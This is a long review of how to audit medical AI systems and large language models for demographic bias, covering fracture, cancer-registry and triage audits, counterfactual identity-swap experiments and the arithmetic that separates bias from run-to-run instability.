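Privacy rules make real records hard to share, so an auditor might ask an LLM to write synthetic patient records instead. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared LLMs on this task. Larger models wrote more detailed and realistic records, but with more demographic bias. Their records were more polarised by gender, and the racial biases followed no single pattern. Each record can look plausible to a clinician even when the set as a whole misrepresents who gets ill.

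The synthetic patients are only a partial measure of the model's bias, because they show something about its associations but not how it makes decisions. If a model writes 100 patients with a disease, the share of women among them is roughly the model's version of P(woman | disease), the probability that a patient with the disease is a woman. Diagnosis requires the reverse, P(disease | woman, symptoms), the probability that a woman with certain symptoms has the disease.

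Suppose women make up 60% of real patients with a condition but 90% of the patients the model writes (invented figures). The ratio of women to men is 1.5 to 1 among real patients and 9 to 1 among the model's. If the model used the same association to diagnose patients, it would overrate the disease in women relative to men by a factor of six. But the auditor has to test the model's decisions directly, because blood results and a scan could easily outweigh the association, and a model that writes representative patients could still suggest weaker pain relief for some of them.

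Biased synthetic patients can also distort that test. If an LLM describes Black patients as sicker than white patients in the records it generates, a triage system that gives the Black patients more urgent care may be responding correctly to the text. A counterfactual audit avoids this problem because every group gets the same case. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* also recommends that clinicians check synthetic records for validity and completeness.

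### What the fracture audit found

The fracture system scored very well on the usual measures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained it on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and tested it on 400 others, half of them with fractures. It reached an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

The size of the system's lead over the radiologists depended on how the researchers scored uncertain answers. Radiologists could answer that a fracture was likely but needed another scan, and the main analysis counted this answer as negative. When the researchers counted it as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The first method is suited to testing whether the system could help avoid further scans, and the second is closer to a test of who can see a fracture. Anyone comparing an LLM with clinicians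 faces the same choice if the clinicians can say they are unsure.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tried the system on 81 images from Stanford in California, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC barely changed, at 0.980, but sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75%. The system missed 10 of the 40 fractures because they scored below 0.62, the threshold for reporting one. The AUC depends only on ranking, and the system still mostly scored fractures higher than healthy hips, so a hospital that had seen only the AUC would have had no warning of the drop in sensitivity. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%, which caused false alarms for about 12% of the healthy hips. They concluded that the system would have been unusable at Stanford without local adjustment.

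The next step was to compare subgroups. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the characteristics that studies usually report, such as age, sex and ethnicity, and then adding groups that clinicians consider risky for the particular task. These clinical groups can matter more than the demographic ones. In an earlier study by Oakden-Rayner and others, a model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the standard treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The model had partly learned to spot the drain, so it worked worst on the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis.

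Neither kind of comparison showed anything alarming about the fracture system. The AUC was 0.996 for men and 0.994 for women. It was slightly lower for patients over 80, but so was the radiologists'. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test for racial bias.

The most useful discovery came when a radiologist reviewed all ten errors and noticed that several showed hips with abnormal bones or joints. The team then searched the 400 images and found six such hips, all affected by Paget's disease, which distorts the bones, or by a badly deformed joint. The system got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of all the images. It also missed one badly displaced fracture that a human would easily see.

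Three errors in six cases are very weak evidence. They are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the auditors chose this group only after seeing errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who aimed to discover possible failures, accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable. Liu and colleagues want auditors to confirm each one in a larger sample. Using one test to find possible failures and another to confirm them seems right to me, but it means a hospital shouldn't treat a list of suspicious subgroups as a measurement of bias.

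Liu and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing, in which auditors deliberately change the input to make the system fail. They cite DeGrave and colleagues, who showed that the position of a patient's shoulders could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A counterfactual audit of an LLM works in much the same way.

### Testing a system like a drug

The British Columbia Cancer Registry collects data on every tumour in the province that national and international rules require it to record. Rule-based software flagged about 127,000 pathology reports a year as reportable, and experts had to read them all to remove the roughly 38,000 it had flagged by mistake. The registry built a language model to take over this second check. On test data, the model was 98% accurate for reportable tumours and 90% accurate for the rest.

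Gondara and colleagues then audited the model in live use. They drew a random sample of flagged reports and gave each one to both the model and an expert. The experts did not know how any software had classified the reports, so those classifications could not influence them. Because the model and the experts were given the same reports, any gap between their results could not be due to one having harder reports.

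The audit was an equivalence trial, a design for showing that two treatments work about equally well. In such a trial, the auditors first choose a margin δ, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. In this audit it was 2 percentage points. They then calculate a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true difference between the model and the experts. If the whole range lies within the margin, the model passes. If the whole range lies outside, the model differs from the experts by too much. If the range lies partly inside the margin and partly outside, the result is inconclusive and the auditors need more cases.

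The number of reports they need is

N = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) / δ]² × p × (1 − p).

Here p is the experts' expected accuracy, which the registry put at 98%. The value z₁ limits the risk of passing a model that is not equivalent, and z₂ limits the risk of failing to recognise one that is. At the levels the registry chose, both are 1.96, so N = 2 × (3.92 / 0.02)² × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 1,506 reports.

The model failed, with an accuracy of 85% for reportable tumours and 70% for the others. At the registry's volume, it would have rejected roughly 13,000 reports a year that belonged in the database.

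Much of the problem came from how the team chose its data. To cover every type of non-reportable tumour, it included far more of the rare types than the registry normally receives. It then tested the model on a random fifth of the same collection, so the test had the same unrealistic mix. The team also tuned the model's thresholds on this data and, like the fracture system's threshold at Stanford, they did not work well in practice.

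The registry trained two simpler models on 40,000 randomly chosen reports and counted a report as reportable if either model did. The new system passed a second audit and went into routine use. However, Gondara and colleagues do not break down the audit result by type of tumour. On test data, the new system was 98% accurate for reportable tumours but 92% for the others, so it is unclear whether the others would have met a two-point margin on their own.

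This is the best evidence here that a formal audit can catch a serious failure in a working health system and lead to a repair. But it comes from a registry, where mistakes mainly distort statistics and research. The audit also sampled only reports that the older software had flagged, so it could not reveal tumours the software had missed.

The registry also did not compare groups of patients. It would need about 1,506 reports from a particular group to give the same assurance for that group. If the group accounted for 5% of reports, a random sample would have to contain about 30,000 reports to include that many. A smaller sample would be enough if it deliberately included more of the group's reports, provided the records include group membership.

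### Clinicians as the standard

The registry's audit compared the model with experts and also used the experts' answers as the correct ones. If the experts tend to make a certain mistake and the model makes it too, the audit scores the model as correct.

Comparing a system with clinicians is still worthwhile, because the alternative to the system is usually a clinician, who also makes mistakes. But Liu and colleagues point out that only a few programmes, such as breast cancer screening in the UK, routinely measure clinicians' accuracy on particular tasks. Auditors therefore often have to test the clinicians too, on the same cases and preferably against labels from an independent source. The fracture study used surgical records and later scans as its labels.

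*Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), an audit of nursing care plans written by an LLM, calls for research on whether such systems reproduce human biases or make them worse. Hospitals need to know which, but matching the staff's existing bias is a poor reason to approve a system, because one product can repeat the same error on every shift and in every ward.

### Scoring free text

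Auditors could mark the answers from the fracture system and the registry's models right or wrong. Care plans can't be graded that simply, because a plan can be safe but leave things out, or cover everything and still be useless to a patient who lives alone. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* therefore combines a count of the themes that appear in plans for different groups with expert ratings of the plans' clinical quality.

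Counting themes and scoring quality each catch differences that the other can miss. A count would not detect vaguer instructions for one group if the plans for both groups mention the same themes. Plans might also be equally good on average but mention the cost of treatment only to patients described as poor, which a quality score would miss. Whether that second difference is bias depends on whether it helps the patient, so a clinician still has to judge it. The study used simulated cases, and the researchers want the method tested on real clinical data and other models.

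Other groups are writing procedures for single tasks. Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure for evaluating ambient scribes on accuracy, fairness, coherence and resilience.

### Acting on the results

After testing, the auditors decide what to do about the failures. The fracture audit recommended further monitoring of patients with deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, excluding them from the system's intended use. Exclusion works only if someone can identify these patients before the system reads their X-rays. Liu and colleagues also worry that it could create a two-tier service. For example, a hospital that stopped using an AI triage adviser for Spanish-speaking patients would protect them from bad advice, but they might wait longer than everyone else.

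Liu and colleagues suggest setting hard stop thresholds in advance. These are minimum levels of performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the system. Without one, staff who have come to rely on the system may find reasons to keep it. Sudden withdrawal can also hurt patients, so the hospital needs a plan for working without the system. The hospital should also report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

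Someone also needs the authority to act on an audit's findings. In *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with four layers: bias, explainability, performance and safety, and compliance with rules and ethics. Its main addition is a fixed process for turning measurements into decisions. For instance, technical staff measure bias, and a clinical governance body decides what to do about it. When fairness measures conflict, Palama and colleagues want that body to minimise clinical harm rather than simply equalise a number. This is sensible, but it leaves open the hard question of how to weigh harm to one group against harm to another, since reducing missed emergencies in one group may mean longer waits for another.

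The second layer of Palama and colleagues' framework needs particular care with LLMs. They consider an explanation meaningful if clinicians can understand it and it is medically plausible, relevant to the decision and stable across similar patients. An LLM can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one. Stability is easier to check, since auditors can submit similar cases and compare the explanations. The whole framework is a proposal drawn from the literature and has not been tested in a hospital trial.

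### What an audit costs

Expert time is the main resource the audit needs. The registry gave its experts one minute per report, so 1,506 reports took about 25 hours. To make this manageable, it now spreads the sample over a year, at about 126 reports or two hours of work a month. A month's sample is enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it can miss a small one. A model that is 98% accurate should make two or three errors in 126 reports, while one that is 85% accurate should make about 19. A fall from 98% to 96% would add only two or three errors, which could easily be due to chance. If the model changes partway through the year, the annual total combines results from two different systems.

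Most LLM tasks would take more work to audit. Checking a summary against a long patient record takes far longer than a minute, and experts agree less about what makes a good summary than about whether a tumour is reportable. If expected accuracy were 90% instead of 98%, the registry's formula would require about 6,900 cases for the same margin. Even at ten minutes each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. A hospital that accepted a 5-point margin would need only about 1,100 cases, but it would then tolerate a much larger gap between the system and its staff.

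The fracture study also took a lot of work. Thirteen clinicians each read 400 X-rays, and the researchers traced surgical records and later scans to establish the correct answers. Few small hospitals could repeat this for every product they buy. Liu and colleagues add that auditors need both clinical and computing skills, which medical schools don't normally teach together, and that clinicians trained in both are rare in the UK and Australia. They favour joint audits by developers and hospitals. A small hospital could still list the likely failures and check a small sample of its own cases, while the developer pays for the larger comparisons between patient groups.

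## Experiments that change only the patient's identity

Counterfactual audits avoid much of the work of establishing correct answers. The method comes from labour economics. Researchers sent employers CVs identical except for the applicant's name, and applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recounts. Language models are easier to study this way than employers. A model can answer thousands of versions of the same case, and if each version goes into a new conversation, earlier versions can't influence the answer.

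### The steps of a counterfactual audit

The auditor starts with cases drawn from real patient records or written for the test. If an LLM writes the cases, the auditor should not test that model on them.

The auditor then makes versions of each case that differ only in the cue. The auditor can swap one identity for another, such as "59-year-old woman" for "59-year-old man", or add a phrase such as "requires an interpreter" to a case that didn't mention identity. The auditor leaves out cases where the swap would make no medical sense, such as a complication of pregnancy.

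Auditors then give the model every version with the same instructions and settings. They usually turn the randomness down and ask for an answer in a fixed form that they can score automatically, such as a triage level from 1 to 5. Free text, such as a care plan, often needs expert raters.

Finally, the auditor compares the answers within each pair. Suppose a model gives the man and the woman different triage levels in 120 of 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 12%. If the woman gets the less urgent level in 60 of those pairs and the man in the other 60, the model is inconsistent but favours neither sex overall. If the woman gets it in 100 and the man in 20, the model tends to rate women as less urgent. The flip rate is the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs to report how often each sex got the less urgent level.

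This design gives strong evidence about cause. Studies of real patients compare different people, who differ in many ways besides race or sex. Here only the identity cue differs, so if the answers change more than they would on repeated runs of the same prompt (the instability floor), the changed words caused the difference. The experiment doesn't explain why the model reacted to those words.

The evidence about harm is much weaker. No patient receives care based on the answers, and no clinician can overrule them. Without a label for the correct answer, the auditor can't tell which answer in a pair was wrong. Results from tidy vignettes may not carry over to real notes, where a patient's identity may appear only in a pronoun or a remark about a spouse. *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* (Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies, four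 of which reported no significant bias. None of the 38 directly assessed bias in a deployed system.

### Early studies and the audit by Omar and colleagues

Early studies of bias in medical chatbots were small. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues tested four commercial models, including GPT-4, with nine questions about discredited beliefs on race and biology, asking each question five times. Every model repeated some of these beliefs, and its answers varied between runs. In 2024, Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several clinical tasks. When they changed only the patient's race or gender, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients. When they asked it to write patient cases, it produced demographic stereotypes. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

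*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) reported the first version of a far larger experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had 24 versions, one without any stated identity and 23 with a label for race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income or housing. Nine other models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 mini, answered four multiple-choice questions about each version: whether the case was urgent, what tests the patient needed, where to treat them, and whether a mental health assessment was indicated. This produced 432,000 answers.

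The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 cases, half of them real, each presented in 32 versions. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+.

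The size of the effect depended heavily on the question, and for urgency it was small. In the 2024 data, labels such as Black, unhoused or transgender raised the average urgency score across the nine models by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the question had only two possible answers, this means one or two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients. The largest significant difference that Omar and colleagues mention for a single model was about five or six per 100.

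Models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those labelled low-income. In Qwen 2 72B, the high-income label raised the testing score by 7.4%. This is the hardest difference to defend, because a patient's income has almost no bearing on whether a scan would help. A model might be factoring in what the patient can afford, but the question was about medical need.

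The differences were largest for mental health assessments, which Omar and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend if the patient was unhoused. Some of this difference could be defensible, since mental illness is more common among homeless people. Sexual orientation is a much weaker reason to recommend a mental health assessment for someone who came in with chest pain.

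The published study also compared the models with a baseline derived from physicians. Its best-known result is that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes this as a comparison with other groups of patients, which is a different claim. A physician baseline shows how far the models' advice differs from clinical judgement. To learn whether the models are more biased than doctors, researchers would also have to give doctors the labelled versions and measure how much their answers changed.

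In the 2024 version, Omar and colleagues compared each group's average score with the average for the unlabelled cases. Comparing averages is a good way to find a consistent difference, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. The triage audits that followed in 2026 looked at individual pairs.

### Gender in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* tested how a patient's gender affects triage by five language models, using records from a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. The records contained no names, so the auditors gave each patient an invented first name that matched the recorded gender and race. They made a second version of each case with the opposite gender and a new name. They excluded 22 cases involving conditions such as pregnancy or prostate trouble, which left 9,346 pairs. The models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index.

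The audit reports the flip rate and the ratio of flips in which the woman was rated less urgent to those in which the man was. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from these two figures.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
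| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

Nemotron changed its answer most often, but almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek changed its answer at a typical rate but showed the clearest bias, rating the woman less urgent more than twice as often as the man. For chest pain, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. Studies of emergency care have found that staff also underestimate the urgency of women with heart problems.

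Other results did not match the human pattern. Among patients under 45, Gemini 3 Flash slightly favoured women, but among those over 65 it rated the woman as less urgent than the man about twice as often as the reverse. In research on heart attacks, younger women do worst compared with men of the same age. An auditor who looked for bias only where doctors are known to show it could have missed the bias against older women.

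A flip rate can overstate how often a model reacts to the patient's identity. *EQUITRIAGE* also ran a "blind" test that removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced pronouns such as "she" with "they". The two versions of a case should then be the same text, so any remaining flips probably come from the model's instability. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, which suggests that nearly all of its original flips were reactions to the cue. GPT-4.1-Nano's fell by about half, to 4.8%. But three models flipped about as often as before or more often. DeepSeek's rate stayed at 11.9%, Mistral's was 13.5% and Nemotron's rose to 63.5%.

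*EQUITRIAGE* nevertheless treats all five flip rates as signs of sensitivity to gender. It measured the instability floor directly only for Gemini, by running 500 cases twice. The evidence of bias in DeepSeek is still good, because its flips leaned against women when the gender was visible but were evenly split in the blind test. For Mistral and Nemotron, there is little evidence that gender caused most flips.

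The auditors also replaced some first names with others of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. This flipped 18.5% of Gemini's answers, compared with 11.7% when both name and gender changed. The auditors accessed Gemini through different providers for the two tests, which may account for part of the gap. Still, an auditor who used only one name for each group could easily mistake the effect of that name for an effect of the patient's group.

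The two models that leaned against women also did so for different reasons. When the auditors changed the gender but kept the original name, DeepSeek still lowered women's urgency ratings about 1.6 times as often as men's, while Gemini's flips were balanced unless the name changed too. Deleting the word "woman" might therefore help with DeepSeek but do little for Gemini. Telling the models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's tilt but raised GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%, so it was not a general remedy either.

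All five models also did poorly at the task, choosing the same level as the nurse in only 35% to 44% of cases and greatly underusing level 1, the most urgent. The sample contained far more level 1 patients than a normal emergency department sees, so the flip rates don't predict how many real patients a model would affect.

### Adding one detail to a child's record

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source models from the Qwen2.5, MedGemma, MedLLaMA2 and GPT-OSS families on records of 352 children's emergency visits. The researchers added one detail at a time, such as the child's race, insurance or housing, and instructed the models to ignore such details unless they directly changed the clinical urgency. They first ran every case five times without changes and dropped one small MedGemma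 model from the later analysis because it gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases.

The clearest comparison is between the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and a copy that the researchers trained further on triage cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which an added detail made each model's answer less or more urgent.

| Added detail | Ordinary: less urgent | Ordinary: more urgent | Retrained: less urgent | Retrained: more urgent |
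|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| White | 8.8 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Black | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Stable housing | 18.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Adding "White" changed the ordinary model's answer in about 16% of cases, and adding "Black" changed it in 19%. Most of these changes have little to do with race, because the model seems to react to almost any extra line of text. The evidence of bias is therefore the difference between the effects of two added lines, which is small for race but large for housing and language. The ordinary model tended to rate a child as less urgent if the family had a stable home and more urgent if it did not.

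Across all the added details, the retrained model's answer changed in 5.3% of cases, compared with 16.0% for the ordinary model. A model could also achieve a low rate by ignoring everything added to the record, so Aljohani and colleagues also added details that should matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model raised the urgency in every case and the ordinary one in 86%. More auditors should include a check like this, because otherwise they may give a good score to a model that ignores important details.

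The retrained model also did well on 245 separate cases written in the style of the official triage handbook, but its training material also included 245 handbook-style cases, so the test may not have been independent. Most of the rest of its training used triage levels assigned by nurses, so the model may give consistent answers and still repeat the nurses' mistakes.

Among the other models, larger size and medical training did not reliably make answers more consistent. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, changed its answer in 41% of cases, as did MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medicine. The results for a related model, MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, are hard to reconcile. It changed its answer for more than 70% of the added demographic and living-condition details, but for only 17% of all added details, which should include these.

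### When the auditor knows which patient got worse

In studies by Omar and colleagues and by Aljohani and colleagues, several models treated homeless patients as more urgent. Neither study could determine whether the extra urgency was a mistake. The UT Southwestern audit by Jarrett and colleagues could determine this because it used patients' later outcomes as labels.

The models erred in the opposite direction. According to the summary of the results in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, they wrongly lowered patients' priority because of frequent emergency department visits, psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use or age, but not because of race.

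The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement about homelessness. Omar and Aljohani and their colleagues asked about one patient at a time, so a cautious model could call every patient urgent. Jarrett and colleagues made the models choose between two patients, so moving one up meant moving the other down. The pain audit cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the choice between rating and ranking affected the answers about as much as the demographic details did. A hospital should therefore test a triage product with the kind of question its nurses will ask.

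The audit by Jarrett and colleagues is the best evidence among the triage audits that a social detail can lead a model to a worse decision. It also suggests that an audit limited to race and sex could miss the most harmful details.

### Wording that judges the patient

Many of those cues enter a record as a clinician's opinion. One doctor might write that a patient "still has 10/10 pain", and another that he "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how such wording affects nine models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0.

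Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They prepared 21 stigmatising replacements for each note. Seven cast doubt on the patient, seven blamed the patient and seven insulted the patient's character. The vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. The researchers used between one and 21 replacements at a time and also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 1,920 prompts per model for each disease.

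The models chose among four treatment plans. The least intensive scored 0, the most intensive 100 and the two in between 50. For the sickle cell patient, the options ran from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading stigmatising notes. Across the models, a single stigmatising sentence lowered the scores, and more sentences lowered them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient had the largest effect on treatment.

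These effects were much larger than those of race, gender and the other demographic details. A hospital that tests its model only by swapping "Black" for "white" might conclude that the model is fair and still get worse advice for patients whose doctors distrust them.

The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the rewritten notes sometimes lose facts as well as changing the tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has eight to ten pain crises a year and missed an appointment because he had trouble getting there. In the stigmatising version, he is in the emergency department "frequently" and "no-showed". A model could reasonably react to the missing explanation. Second, more intensive treatment scores higher, although it is not always better care. Stronger pain relief is probably right for a sickle cell crisis, but a patient with knee pain does not necessarily benefit from both an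 MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon.

For each disease, Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the model that had reacted most strongly. Letting the model reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking it to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well. The models apparently failed to identify many of the phrases that influenced them.

### Ambiguous cases of eating disorder

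*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that race had a very large effect, but only when the diagnosis was uncertain. The small effect of demographics in the previous experiment therefore doesn't show that newer models have generally stopped reacting to race.

The researchers wrote 1,152 short cases. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder in which people severely restrict their food, and half were ambiguous. Each case began with the patient's gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and type of neighbourhood, which the researchers varied while keeping the symptoms the same. They tested a cheaper and a more capable model from each of five families: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, and two models each from DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

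In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they often chose depression instead, and how often depended on race:

| Patient | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latino or Latina | 7.4% | 71% |

The models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of the ambiguous cases when the patient was Asian. All ten models were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in white patients. The models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about white women, and they diagnosed anorexia in only seven of 720 answers about Latino men. An audit that analyzed race and sex separately would have missed much of this.

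McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were over six times more likely than white patients to get a depression diagnosis. That figure is an odds ratio (6.09 after adjustment for the other patient details), which compares the odds of a diagnosis rather than its probability. If 62% of patients get a diagnosis, the odds are 62 to 38. In plain percentages, Black patients got the diagnosis 2.5 times as often as white patients with identical symptoms, which is still a very large difference.

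The study does not show which patients got the wrong diagnosis. One ambiguous case describes low mood after a stressful event, a poor appetite and no preoccupation with food or weight. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis, perhaps a better one than anorexia, so the models may have misdiagnosed some white patients. The researchers also allowed only one diagnosis per answer. A model that considered depression slightly more likely for Black patients would have to name only depression for them, while in normal use it might list both conditions for everyone. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size could be much smaller in a real conversation. The study did not test GPT-5 or Gemini.

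Ambiguity is probably an important reason why counterfactual audits disagree. A patient's identity is less able to affect the answer when the symptoms settle it. Consistent with this, Omar and colleagues found their largest differences in mental health, where doctors have few objective tests. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because pain is also hard to measure and the 2026 pain audit found no reliable overall difference by race or sex.

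### Summaries of real care records

In the experiments above, models made decisions. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, studied how they summarise records, which LLMs already do in everyday work. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with the gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024, and the others were older.

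A summary has no single correct answer that could change with the patient's gender, so Rickman compared the summaries' tone, words and themes. Llama 3's summaries showed no difference between men and women on any of the study's measures. Gemma's summaries emphasized men's physical and mental health problems more and described them more directly, and they more often played down women's needs.

This study used text from real social care work, which avoids a common weakness of counterfactual audits. English councils base the amount of help they give people on their needs, so a woman whose summary understates her needs could get fewer hours of care. Rickman did not test whether this happens, which would require giving social workers the paired summaries and comparing the care they recommend.

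## Separating bias from noise in counterfactual audits

An auditor who finds a flip rate of 12% has to compare it with the instability floor before calling any of it bias. Simply subtracting the floor can hide a real effect. The auditor's choice of cases, words that signal identity, and answers the model may give can also create or hide a difference.

### How often models contradict themselves

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the floor for clinical agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. For each of 16 invented patients, the agent assigned an urgency level, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided whether to admit the patient, chose pain relief and documented the visit. The researchers ran each case ten times with the same text and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so 16 patients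 and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the two runs disagreed in 374 of these comparisons, or 8.7%.

The flip rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care but 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the flips may reflect a vague question as well as an unstable model. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. Because all the disagreement came from the other 21, a flip rate depends heavily on how many borderline cases an auditor includes.

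The researchers then repeated the test with five more models:

| Model | Instability floor |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% |

The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of the table. Six models and 16 cases are too few to explain what determines a model's floor, but they are enough to show that an auditor can't use one model's floor for another.

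Much of the noise floor comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. When Bellibatlu and colleagues set it to zero on the four models they ran on their own computer, three stopped giving contradictory answers and Phi-3 Mini nearly did. The floor for gpt-oss-20b, which they reached over the internet, fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. On shared servers, a model's numerical results can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same time.

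Auditing at temperature zero makes sense only if the product also runs at temperature zero. At that setting, the model always gives its most likely answer, so a cue that raises the chance of admission from 49% to 51% would flip the answer every time, while one that raises it from 60% to 90% would never flip it. At ordinary settings, the second cue does far more harm. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of Claude Haiku's noise floor, but it tests a different system unless the hospital's product also takes a majority vote.

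Stable averages across repeated runs do not prove that the noise floor is low either. Omar and colleagues re-ran 100 of their emergency cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, individual answers can still flip often if changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### The arithmetic of a flip

Suppose a model decides whether to recommend admission. Let p₁ be the probability that it does so for the first version of a case and p₂ the probability for the second. The auditor runs each version once. The answers differ if the model recommends admission only for the first version or only for the second, so

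expected flip rate = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

If the auditor instead runs the first version twice, both probabilities are p₁, so the floor for that version is f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁). The floor for the second version is f₂ = 2p₂(1 − p₂).

The expected flip rate multiplies out to p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. The average of the two floors is p₁ + p₂ − p₁² − p₂². Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p₁² + p₂² − 2p₁p₂, which is (p₂ − p₁)². This gives the result that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive:

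expected flip rate = (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (p₂ − p₁)².

Identity adds only the square of its effect to the flip rate. An effect of ten percentage points, or 0.1, adds 0.01, which is one extra flip per 100 cases. An effect of three points adds about one per 1,000.

Suppose the model recommends admission with probability 0.5 for a man and 0.6 for a woman with the same symptoms. The expected flip rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. The man's floor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so an auditor who measured the floor only on the man's version might conclude that sex makes no difference. But the woman's floor is 0.48, which makes the average floor 0.49, and the squared difference between the two probabilities adds the remaining 0.01. The flip rate can also fall below the reference floor. With probabilities of 0.7 for the man and 0.8 for the woman, the flip rate is 0.38, while the man's floor is 0.42.

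The direction of the flips is much more informative. If the auditor runs both versions of 400 independent cases once, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the expected results are:

| | Woman: admit | Woman: don't admit |
|---|---|---|
| **Man: admit** | 120 | 80 |
| **Man: don't admit** | 120 | 80 |

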